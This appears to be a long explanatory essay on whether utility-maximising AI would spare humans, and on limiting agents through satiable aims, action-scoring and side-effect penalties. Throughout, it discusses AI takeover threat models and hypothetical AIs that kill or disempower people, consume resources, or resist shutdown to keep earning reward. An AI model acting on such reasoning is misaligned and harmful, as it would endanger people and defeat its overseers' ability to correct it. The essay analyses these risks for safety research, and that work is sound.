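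Both agents would use up unused matter, the eudaimonia maximiser because it could always create more people or provide richer lives. It would leave a star intact only if people gained more from looking at it than from living on what the agent could build from it.

A eudaimonia maximiser aims for human lives to go well, not for everything humans care about to go well. An agent with the second goal would protect aliens and deer for their own sake if people, after reflection, cared about them in that way. A eudaimonia maximiser would protect them only as far as this improved human lives. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a critic who would be glad to see a galaxy full of strange beings pursuing their own ends. He replies that he would be glad too, but that this gladness is a human value, and an agent without it would have no reason to bring such a galaxy about. A eudaimonia maximiser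 may also lack it. Carlsmith thinks that if Fridman woke among peaceful aliens who made nothing but paperclips, he should mostly leave them alone.

Whether the agent fights its rivals depends more on how much fighting would destroy than on its goal. In the comments on nostalgebraist's second post, the reader quetzal_rainbow disputed the claim that wrapper-minds would be in permanent conflict. If a paperclip maximiser has a 60% chance of beating a staple maximiser, the two can divide the universe in that proportion. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting would give the stronger side 48% on average and the weaker side 32%, so both would rather have 60% and 40%. A eudaimonia maximiser could make the same bargain, and people would then flourish in its share. The two agents would also divide up anything that neither of them valued.

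Even an agent whose goal is exactly right may take control away from people. In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) argues that the usual case for expecting a takeover doesn't require an AI with bad values. If a superintelligence could take over very easily, without doing anything it objected to, it might do so to gain the last 1% of what it wanted, even if a future run by humans already gave it the other 99%. He allows that a sufficiently virtuous AI might refuse because it cared about fairness and legitimacy. But a eudaimonia maximiser would weigh people's interest in governing themselves against whatever it could achieve by governing them.

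### Nearly right for whom?

The case that a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous relies on examples like boredom and on the extremal Goodhart argument, that two similar standards diverge at extremes. Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that the Goodhart argument applies however small the difference between the standards is, which is awkward because humans' values also differ from one another.

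Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life inside a machine that simulated love and discovery, both futures that Yudkowsky calls worthless. Carlsmith also mentions classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have a great deal in common, but a classical utilitarian with a universe to optimise would fill it with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would empty it.

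Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient empirical claim that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Nate Soares predicted that the first advanced AIs would be a mess of interconnected parts, and that their final goals would depend on how they happened to resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith thinks this describes people rather well. Pushed far enough, the argument would lead someone to trust nobody with the future except herself as she is now, because tomorrow she might read a book that changed her slightly.

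Carlsmith doesn't hold that view, because he thinks a great many humans would make a far better future than one full of paperclips. The case of humans suggests that the argument lacks a premise about which differences matter. But if some differences between humans do matter, no single utility function is exactly right for everyone. A function perfect for Yudkowsky would give Carlsmith's friends less bliss than they wanted, and any compromise will be only nearly right for most people.

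In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith examined whether value is fragile, meaning that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimised intensely for one will be very poor by the other's standards. This is false for some pairs of agents. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be happy in a world that a paperclip maximiser has optimised, though the reverse isn't true. People who care mainly about preventing suffering needn't mind a universe of staples or rocks.

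He also argued that paperclips are a misleading example of a small error, because they have almost nothing in common with what people value. He suggested a different example, an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimise before its behaviour became terrible. In his view, neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the Goodhart argument shows when value is fragile.

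The kind of error probably matters at least as much as its size. The formula 3 ln a + 2 ln b + ln c, used earlier to divide 90 units of resources among three aims, can represent what people want. Their best split is 45, 30 and 15. Suppose an agent gets the weights badly wrong by treating the aims as equally important, and gives each of them 30. People lose about as much as if the agent had known the right weights but had only 82.5 units to spend (roughly 8% less). If the agent instead omits the third aim, which has the smallest weight, c falls to zero and people's utility falls without limit. An agent could therefore misjudge how much every part of flourishing matters and still give people good lives, but it could ruin their lives by omitting one minor part. Yudkowsky's examples are all omissions, and Carlsmith reports a similar criticism from Katja Grace, an AI researcher, that they are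 rather specific ways of being slightly different.

### One written function or a bargain among many minds

If no one can write the function without mistakes, it might be safer not to rely on one function, as a reader called interstice suggested in the comments on nostalgebraist's second post. A civilisation of humanlike AIs that reached a bargain among themselves might end up behaving like a single wrapper-mind. But interstice thought that small errors in the design of those AIs might still lead to a good bargain, whereas a small error in one written utility function could destroy everything of value. Similarly, physicists can describe a ball's flight by applying Newton's laws moment by moment or by finding the one path that satisfies a condition on the whole flight. The two descriptions are equivalent, but a change that looks small in one may look large in the other.

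An example suggests when this would work. Suppose a good life requires ten things and is worthless without any one of them. There are a thousand AIs, each of which values nine of the ten, and each thing is left out by about the same number of AIs. If one of these AIs controlled everything, every life would be worthless. If all thousand bargain over how to run one shared world, each of the ten things has about 900 supporters and none is lost. But if they divide the universe and each AI runs its own part, every part lacks something essential and every life is again worthless. Bargaining also fails if all the AIs leave out the same thing, which is quite likely if they are copies of one design.

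Carlsmith considered the same two pictures. If many agents with slightly wrong values each optimise their own territory, the result may be a patchwork of paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which is no better than paperclips alone. He recognised the intuition that something healthier happens when agents "rub up against each other", but said he had not seen a strong argument for it. The example of the thousand AIs is a limited argument for it, which depends on the AIs sharing a world and making different mistakes.

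quetzal_rainbow asked why nostalgebraist thought that ordinary minds, unlike wrapper-minds, would not be hostile to anything with sufficiently different values. The comment cites *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Yudkowsky in which humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children. The humans look for ways to respect the aliens' culture, but still decide to stop them by force. Neither species is a wrapper-mind, and quetzal_rainbow concluded that even such minds can come into destructive conflict over small differences in values. Humans may therefore clash with others much as wrapper-minds do, but be more able to change their minds about it later.

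### Flourishing as something people do

All of this treats eudaimonia as an amount. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues that this is a mistake and returns to Aristotle's idea that flourishing is an activity. According to the essay, rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship, art and sport, and try to do them well, rather than directing their actions at final goals.

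The essay's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many ways for mathematics to be good, such as elegance, rigour and clear exposition, but he also thinks the best work belongs to a larger story and leads to more good work of many kinds. The essay takes this to mean that a mathematician promotes excellent mathematics by doing excellent mathematics. Its general formula is "promote x x-ingly", so a friend deepens a friendship by acting as a friend, and a kind person spreads kindness by being kind.

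A maximiser separates means from ends, and the essay argues that this spoils both. If speaking openly to a friend is valuable only for what it leads to, it is hard to find anything in a friendship that is good in itself. If it is valuable only in itself, it becomes a kind of ritual, and friends have no reason to care whether they grow closer. In real life, speaking openly is part of the friendship and also helps it to continue.

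The essay makes two further arguments against treating flourishing as a quantity. One is that people keep a practice healthy by influencing it only through good contributions. Scientists who cared solely about spreading the truth might use fraud, bribery and threats when they felt sure they were right. Science works much better when they submit their evidence and let others judge it, partly because each of them may be wrong about what is true or where the field should go. A machine that wanted science to flourish would likewise have to limit itself to good contributions.

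The other argument concerns extreme cases. If Aristotle's philosophy was among the best ever written, should a machine fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece that each produce it again? Should it prefer one long history of philosophy to a thousand short ones? A philosopher trying to write a good book doesn't need to answer these questions, and according to the essay, any answer would be arbitrary.

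These arguments count quite strongly against the idea of an exactly right eudaimonia maximiser. Yudkowsky holds that the correct function exists but is very long. If the essay is right, people's values may not determine a single function once the choices are strange enough. People can still make many ordinary comparisons, such as judging two thriving towns better than one. But a hard optimiser searches for the best option everywhere, including among cases that people cannot judge, and its designers would have had to choose an answer for those cases with no fact to guide them.

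### Could the practice be the goal?

An obvious reply is that a designer who wants a practice can make the practice the goal. Charlie Steiner said something similar in a comment on nostalgebraist's second post, written before the essay came out. He said that if you want dynamics, you can program them in, and he saw nothing wrong with the result still being equivalent to some fixed goal. The Gradient's essay concedes in its notes that any way of acting can formally be rewritten as maximising some utility function.

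It even describes a suitable function. For an agent devoted to kindness, the value of an action a is

V(a) = f(kindness of a) + g(expected kindness of the agent's later actions, given a)

Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. Visiting a lonely neighbour scores 8 for kindness and 1 for its effect on the future, 9 in all. Spending the afternoon learning to nurse scores 7 and 2.5, or 9.5 in all, so the agent prefers it. Terrorising the town until everyone behaves kindly scores 1 for the act itself and at most 3 for its effect on the future, so the agent refuses, however much kindness the terror would produce. A maximiser that added up all future kindness would terrorise the town if doing so produced enough of it.

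So whether the reply succeeds depends on how the practice enters the goal. If the agent maximises the amount of practice in the world, it has all the problems the essay objects to. A machine that maximised mathematics, for example, would have reason to seize the planet and fill it with mathematicians. If the goal instead scores how the agent itself acts, as in the formula above, the reply succeeds, and so does much of the essay's case. The agent has a utility function, and could even be a wrapper-mind if the formula never changed, but it has no reason to do terrible things for the sake of a better total.

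Vladimir Nesov suggested a third version, also in a comment that predates the essay. The goal might be a living civilisation that works out what it wants to happen, and the AI would then carry out its decision. But he pointed out that this civilisation would be part of the goal and not necessarily part of the outcome. If it decided that something else would be better than its own continued existence, the AI would create that instead, and the civilisation might never exist except as a calculation. On Aristotle's view, that could leave out flourishing, which consists in people living and deciding. The civilisation could avoid this by deciding that it wanted to go on living.

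The essay also claims that practices are a stable and competitive way for an agent to act, because doing something well tends to provide the means of doing more of it. In its example, someone who dreams of great acting could first become president of the United States and then use her fame to get good parts, or she could start in a regional theatre, act well, and be invited to work with better and better directors. The second route brings her skills and contacts that are useful mainly for acting, and it works well enough that she has little need for power in general. The essay supports the claim with examples and reports no experiments. The claim seems plausible for acting and mathematics, but in some fields people with money or political power regularly defeat those who are merely good at the work.

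The essay acknowledges that a practice does not protect what lies outside it. An AI mathematician, for example, might harvest the Earth for computing power. According to the essay, some such actions may not count as doing mathematics, though the boundary is hard to draw. In another example, an AI marriage therapist on Mars looks after one couple very well while taking the Earth apart to become a better therapist for them. The essay's solution is a set of virtues that apply to every activity, so that the therapist has to treat everyone kindly, honestly and respectfully, not only its clients.

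The fate of the wild animals and aliens then depends on whether the agent's idea of kindness includes them. If it includes only people, clearing a forest where animals live to build a hospital can score 10 out of 10. The upper limit on g stops the agent from doing unkind things to bring about a kinder future, but it doesn't protect creatures whose suffering the agent doesn't count as unkindness.

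## An agent with many strange aims and a little care for humans

An AI that acquired its goals from a messy training process could have thousands of aims that nobody chose, most of them strange. Some people find this reassuring because at least one of those aims would probably favour humans. They argue that even a faint preference might be enough, since an agent that controlled the energy of a star could look after humanity with a tiny fraction of it.

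Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this hope in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument doesn't require the AI to have a simple goal. As McAleese notes in *IABIED Book Review* (2026), they expect a mature AI's preferences to be complicated and practically impossible to predict. Soares had made the same point in a parable, which the book's online supplement reprints in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. Two engineers assure each other that their AI won't be single-minded and its values won't be simple. The AI then burns everyone for fuel and fills the galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human shapes perform dances that satisfy the drives it learned in training. The shows are extremely complex, and no two puppets speak the same lines, but nobody is left to watch them. Before this happens, one engineer remarks that humans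 would also look single-minded to a maximiser of titanium cubes, because they would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations and never use one for cubes.

### Partial care and care at a low weight

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that absorbs all human values but gives them a low weight among its other aims from one that absorbs some human values and misses others. People who hope for a small share of the future are picturing the first AI, but an imprecise training process is more likely to produce the second. The second AI could give its human-like aims a high weight without doing people any good. The mind without boredom is the extreme case of this second kind, since it shares every human value but one.

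Their more realistic example is an AI with one drive resembling curiosity and another resembling a love of nature. Observers might well call these drives humane. Once powerful enough, the AI might satisfy its curiosity with vast unconscious calculations and preserve humanity in a version edited to suit its own taste. Good behaviour during training is weak evidence against this. An AI that acts kindly 95% of the time need not be 95% kind, because many different sets of aims could produce the same behaviour while the AI had few options.

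Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's goal could, in principle, refer to people and to whatever those people are trying to achieve, so designers wouldn't have to list every human value and get each weight right. But they think this is far beyond current methods, which give developers only rough and indirect control over what an AI wants.

### The price of sparing people

A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance catches all of the Sun's light, and the Earth blocks a small disc of that sphere. With an Earth radius R of 6,400 kilometres and a distance d of 150 million kilometres, the Earth's share is

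πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in ten billion, which is about one part in 2.2 billion. (The supplement's *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* gives this fraction correctly, but also states it as a percentage that is a hundred times too high.)

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares expecting a superintelligence to leave the Earth some sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send a stranger the money unless he wants to. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would likewise need a reason to leave a gap for the Earth. One reader objected that Arnault refuses strangers because there are so many of them, and that he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species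 from extinction. That may be true, but he would do it because he cares at least slightly about aliens. Yudkowsky also points out that even if Arnault gave $77 to one random project after another, he would run out of money before funding three billion of them, and there are far more possible projects than that.

The AI would give up slightly more than the lost light if it left the gap. Collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth have to orbit faster to stay up, so a gap between them wouldn't stay lined up with the Earth on its own, and the collectors' waste heat could overheat the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The AI would also start out on the Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the rocks into space probes. Leaving them alone would slow it down, and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach.

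Keeping only the people alive would take much less energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI will not spare even that much unless it prefers the result to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. Similarly, hardly anyone feeds a little sugar to the nearest anthill, though most people could.

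Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated the total resources needed to spare humanity at between a billionth and a trillionth of what an AI could eventually control. He was commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, which explains why an AI with no interest at all in people would destroy them. Christiano thought that because so few resources were needed, the important question was whether the AI would be completely indifferent. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods from other cultures and treating fictional characters well.

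### What a small weight buys

How much people get from a small weight depends on the shape of the agent's utility function. Suppose it is a weighted sum of logarithms and the weights add up to 1. Each aim then gets a share of the resources equal to its weight. If the weight on people is one millionth, they get one millionth of everything. For an agent that controls only the Sun, this is

10⁻⁶ ÷ (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 2,200

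times the sunlight that the Earth receives now. The weight could fall to one part in 2.2 billion before people had less than they have today.

Logarithms give minor aims unusually large shares. With square roots instead, shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. If people have a millionth of the weight of a single dominant aim, they get only a trillionth of the resources, about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth now receives. That is roughly 48 kilowatts per person, enough to live on in well-insulated shelters, but the planet outside would freeze.

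If an agent's utility is linear in resources, it gives people everything or nothing, just as the agent with three aims spent all 90 of its units on one of them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared this to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and so buys only peaches. The commenter added that a billionth of the reachable galaxies might be a whole galaxy, and that an AI could do a great deal with its hundred billion stars.

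Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the notes, replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, regardless of the absolute amount. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter might not spare anyone, but he doubted that every advanced AI would be like that. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

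An agent could also lose a fixed amount of utility for each person it killed. In an example from a reader of the notes on Redwood Research's site, the agent loses 1 unit for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion units, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. It would therefore spare them if that meant giving up only the Sun. But it would kill them if the delay involved in sparing them meant losing a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, which is worth 100 trillion units. The agent compares absolute amounts, so it makes no difference that a galaxy is only a billionth of the total.

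| Agent's concern for people | What people get |
|---|---|
| Logarithm, weight of one millionth | A millionth of the resources |
| Square root, a millionth of the main aim's weight | A trillionth |
| Linear, lower score per unit than another use | Nothing |
| Fixed loss for each death | Survival, if it costs fewer than eight million stars |

A small positive weight on human welfare can protect humans only if the agent's other aims have steeply diminishing returns, or if its concern for humans is of a kind that doesn't have to compete with those aims for each unit of resources.

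### How likely is a little kindness?

By kindness, Christiano meant caring about what existing weak agents want, enough to make at least a trivial effort for them. Humans plainly have some of this kindness. They kill cows because it helps them get something else, but many would make a small sacrifice so that cows could live as cows prefer. He estimated that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of weaker beings, and he found it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind.

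He argued that messy preferences make this more likely, because an agent with a trillion loosely related preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. Training would hardly select against such a weak preference, since it would almost never affect what the AI did.

Yudkowsky had listed many accidents of human history that might explain human kindness: people needed to trade favours, lived among relatives, and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thought the list counted against Yudkowsky's conclusion. If ten separate factors each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have ten factors of their own, and their effects would tend to average out. AIs also learn from the writings of humans, who are sometimes kind, and developers reward them for treating people well. Christiano was most impressed by the counterargument that evolution shaped humans' motives before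 they were very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. This continued training could remove an AI's kindness if being kind lowered its score.

These arguments support some probability of kindness, but Christiano's evidence is a single species. McAleese uses a lottery to explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident about a mind they can't predict. Someone who has no idea which number will win can still be nearly sure that it won't be hers. The comparison works if the AI's aims are like a random draw from all possible aims. Christiano denies that they are, because training on human writing and human approval makes some aims much more likely than others. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, recommended the book to general readers in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), but was not persuaded of its thesis and thought it left crucial counterarguments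 unanswered.

An agent with many aims is also more likely to have at least one that is insatiable. Yudkowsky imagines a utility function "with a hundred pieces" and argues that at least one piece would probably always benefit from a little more energy, which is enough to make the agent enclose the Sun. Suppose each of a hundred aims has an independent 5% chance of being insatiable. The chance that at least one is insatiable is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If each aim also has a 5% chance of concerning people, the agent almost certainly has an aim that concerns them. But if only one in twenty of those aims would protect people, the chance that the agent has a protective aim is about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute depends on how many kinds of concern would do people any good.

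### Care for a distorted version of people

Yudkowsky and Soares grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI might pick up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spend a billionth of the universe on it. They then describe what this might mean:

- The AI grants every wish within a small budget of energy, and humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for that.
- It separates people so that they can't kill one another, and most of them ruin their own lives with careless wishes.
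- It governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s, when it was in training.
- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous.
- It copies everyone's mind into a simulation and leaves them alone, and the first to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The AI's other aims could distort its care further. Humans who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI fond of humans might change them for equally sincere reasons.

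In his exchange with Christiano, Soares asked what an AI should do to satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether that would include letting the baby grow up. He also doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might satisfy the preferences of all the fish if it took only $5, but he would rather spend the money on helping them develop and learn the meaning of friendship. That would give the fish something they hadn't asked for, and an AI might be just as keen to share its own enthusiasms with humans.

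Christiano answered that if most people wanted to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the proposed help, they would try something else. Even a modest respect for what people say they want would rule out killing them. This argument is convincing for the crudest failures, such as a paradise for nematodes, because eight billion people would object. It is less convincing for slow changes. Soares was more worried that people would approve of each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Each granted wish might change what people wished for next.

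The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep the existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

### Cheaper substitutes for people

In the calculation with logarithms, diminishing returns lead the agent to divide its resources between aims. Within each aim, it uses only the method that achieves the most with those resources. Suppose one aim is to have more contented humans, and the agent counts anything that passes a certain test as a contented human. A real person takes 1,000 units of resources, and a simple puppet that passes the test takes 1. The aim still receives its millionth of the universe, but the agent uses all of it for puppets, because the same resources make a thousand times as many things that pass the test.

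Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and storing their minds as computer simulations might take around a trillionth. An AI with a very weak preference for human survival might choose whichever option used the fewest resources. Some people would accept life as a simulation, and others would regard it as death.

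An agent that cared about particular individuals would reject most substitutes for them. A parent doesn't want to swap their child for one who needs fewer resources and scores better on some test. For this reason, Christiano defines kindness in terms of the agents that already exist, and contrasts it with a taste for cows that an "optimized cow-shaped object" could satisfy better. But caring about particular individuals is a more specific aim, and therefore less likely to arise by accident.

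### People who die before the sharing begins

The logarithms and cost estimates both describe an agent that has already won. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and he thought conflict was a more likely cause than complete indifference. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might carry out threats to make governments back down, or might be unable to make itself safe from people without killing most of them.

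Humans could fare worse if AIs are in conflict with each other. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month. If both paused for a month to avoid wrecking the climate, together they would lose a negligible fraction of the future. But if only one paused, its rival would become twice its size, and its own share would fall from a half to a third. Even an AI with a real but weak preference for human survival would refuse to give up that sixth of everything, unless it could reach an agreement with its rival and check that the rival kept it.

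Impatience could have the same effect. An AI that valued next month much less than this one would consider a month's delay a greater loss than a billionth of its resources. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would have less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of what it wanted would have lost its value by the time it won.

He thinks killing people may often be a poor strategy, because human coups are surprisingly bloodless and mass murder would provoke resistance that a patient AI could avoid. Readers replied that coup leaders want a population to rule and countries to trade with, and an AI might want neither. In the notes he guessed that if an AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be 25%. He thought it about 85% likely that an AI would have some small motivation to keep people alive, whether because it cared or because other powerful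 beings, such as aliens, would reward it. In later comments he was a little less optimistic, and gave about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. He describes the topic as very speculative, so the figures are best read as his judgement.

Even if people survived, they would have little say over the future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a world in which AIs spare humanity but keep almost everything else. Its argument also depends on AIs caring about humans to some extent, perhaps as much as humans would care about the survival of a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a happy human reserve would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could otherwise have filled the stars.

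### Humanity's record with other species

Humans are a powerful kind of agent with many values, including some care for weaker beings, and other species have had to live with the results. A 2019 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that people had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century, and that around a million animal and plant species were at risk. Crops and livestock took up more than a third of the world's land. Greenspoon and colleagues, in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), estimated the total weight of several groups:

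| Group | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |

Livestock outweigh all the wild mammals on land by about thirty to one. Yet people have also set aside protected and conserved areas, which covered 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean, according to the *Protected Planet Report 2024*.

The protected share of land is more than 100,000 times the millionth that Christiano was hoping for, which supports his view of how much a powerful agent might give up. But a large overall share doesn't protect every species. A frog that lives in one unprotected valley gains nothing from a national park elsewhere, and most of the species that people wiped out died as a side effect of farming, hunting or the animals that travelled on ships. Governments have also tended to protect high, remote or infertile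 land, where they give up little by doing so. The Earth would be an AI's most valuable territory at the beginning, and would become remote and unimportant to it only after it had spread across the galaxy.

The most numerous large animals are the ones people find useful, but being useful hasn't given them good lives, and they can stop being useful. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are around because some people enjoy having them. He expects the same to happen to cows if laboratories learn to make meat cheaply. People haven't yet replaced cows with something better partly because they don't know how, so some of what looks like restraint may be lack of skill. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book for his blog Astral Codex Ten, restates the case for danger by noting that greater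 intelligence let humans replace chimpanzees and other animals. Chimpanzees have lost much of their forest, but many people would be sorry to see them disappear and pay to prevent it, so both those who think a little care would protect humans and those who doubt it can cite chimpanzees as evidence.

The comparison fails in several ways. Humans may fare better than animals have, because they can tell an AI what they want and bargain over it, and because developers try to make AIs care about people, whereas nobody designed humans to care about animals. But humans may also fare worse. People still depend on forests, insects and fertile soil, so they have selfish reasons to protect them, while a superintelligence might soon need nothing that living things provide.

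Humans also don't optimise one fixed goal. Billions of people have different aims and change their minds, and none of them controls the whole planet. For much of the twentieth century, whaling fleets killed whales in enormous numbers. Campaigners persuaded much of the public that whales were worth more than their oil and meat, and in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Many humpback populations have since recovered. A wrapper-mind that gave whales no weight would have kept hunting them for as long as that served its goal, and no campaign could have changed that goal.

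## An agent with limited aims or a penalty for side effects

A wrapper-mind that wanted only twenty barrels of whale oil would have much less reason to go on hunting once it had them. It would value whales no more than before, but killing more of them would no longer raise its score. Such an agent can search as widely as the paperclip maximiser and satisfy the same four axioms, so not every maximiser consumes everything within reach. It is harder to make this restraint last when the agent is uncertain, and to make it cover the right things.

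### Aims with a limit

An aim is satiable if the agent can meet it in full, after which more resources add nothing to it. Take again the agent with 90 units of resources and three aims, weighted 3, 2 and 1, but let each aim stop counting at 20 units:

U = 3·min(a, 20) + 2·min(b, 20) + min(c, 20)

Here min(a, 20) is the smaller of a and 20. The agent gives 20 units to each aim and scores 120, the maximum. It has no use for the other 30 units.

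But if even one aim has no limit, the agent uses all 90 units. If that aim is C, the agent still gives 20 units each to A and B, then spends the remaining 50 on C. If it is A, the agent spends all 90 on A, as it did with the plain weighted sum.

Uncertainty can have the same effect even when every aim has a limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an accident will destroy everything the agent has achieved, and each spare unit it spends on guards and backups halves this chance. The first spare unit raises its expected utility by 0.6. The tenth adds about 0.001 and the thirtieth about a billionth, but each still helps, so the agent uses all 30. The agent with its twenty barrels might similarly cover a continent with warehouses and guards to be a little surer of keeping them. Instrumental convergence therefore applies to satiable aims too, as long as more resources make success more certain.

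A penalty for disturbing things can stop the agent once these gains become small. If it loses 0.01 points for every unit it takes, it will still take the sixth spare unit, which adds about 0.019 points, but not the seventh, which adds only about 0.009.

| Agent | Units used | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| Three limited aims, certain of success | 60 | 30 |
| The same, but C has no limit | 90 | 0 |
| Three limited aims, 1% risk of losing everything | 90 | 0 |
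| The same, with a cost of 0.01 per unit | 66 | 24 |

If the cost were only a billionth of a point per unit, the agent would take all 90 again.

A penalty can also restrain an agent whose aims have no limit, if those aims have diminishing returns. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the agent that maximises 3 ln a + 2 ln b + ln c stops at 30 units of A, 20 of B and 10 of C, because one more unit of any of them would add less than 0.1. It would stop at the same 60 units if it had a billion available. The agent that maximises 3a + 2b + c, however, takes everything if the penalty is below 3 per unit, and nothing if it is above 3.

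### Scoring actions and histories

A utility function can score what the agent does as well as how the world ends up, as the formula for kindness did. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, relied on this when he argued that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself make an agent pursue goals. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, summarises his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed.

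A robot that only twitches shows why the first premise is true. Its utility function scores 1 whenever it twitches on schedule and 0 whenever it does anything else. No other behaviour could score higher, so the robot maximises its utility perfectly, but it has no use for the iron in anyone's body.

Utility functions over actions can also describe useful agents. For example, an AI could buy timber for a sawmill. At each step it works out which purchase would be the most profitable. It scores 1 for making that purchase if the timber comes from a licensed forest, 1 for buying nothing if it doesn't, and 0 for anything else. If most cheap timber is legal, this agent will earn nearly as much as one that maximises profit. But it will never buy illegal timber, however large the profit, and it would score 0 for seizing a forest.

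Errors in such a function can be fairly harmless. If the designers mistakenly score a purchase as 1 when it should be 0, the agent makes one bad purchase. A mistaken definition of a paperclip is much more dangerous, because the agent can keep raising its score by making more of the wrong thing.

How the agent adds up its scores also affects whether it has a reason to stop people switching it off. The timber buyer has such a reason if it tries to maximize its lifetime total, since every further step could earn another point. It doesn't have that reason if it considers only the present step.

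Another way to limit an agent is to restrict the options it considers. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they choose only among legal moves, so they never consider actions outside the game, such as bribing the referee. This restriction is less reliable at limiting a program's effects. Suppose a chess program in training tried a style of search that used up the computer's memory, and the operating system closed other programs in response. If the freed memory improved its play, training could favour that style, even though the program represented nothing beyond the board.

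These designs restrict how an agent can pursue its goal without adding anything to what it cares about. If a tree in a licensed forest holds the last nest of a rare owl, the timber buyer will still buy the tree, because its rule covers only licences.

According to the reply to Shah, his argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with him. She thinks that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

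Training is one plausible source of such a push. The sawmill's owners can measure profit every day, but they may need years to discover that a licence was forged. They will be tempted to reward profit, and training will then favour agents that are good at making it. Shah's argument shows that the axioms alone don't imply that an agent will be dangerous. We also need a reason to think the agent will care mainly about outcomes, and the way people train AI may provide one.

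### Relative reachability

Designers can't list in advance everything an agent should avoid disturbing, so in the late 2010s researchers looked for a general penalty that would make an agent avoid disturbing things without anyone having to name them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

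total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, β sets the weight of the penalty, and d measures how far the world's state s is from a baseline state s′. The baseline might be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason not to break a hundred. Relative reachability instead considers every possible state x, and measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach:

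d = the average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, gets slightly smaller with each step needed to reach x, and is 0 if the agent can never reach x. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty.

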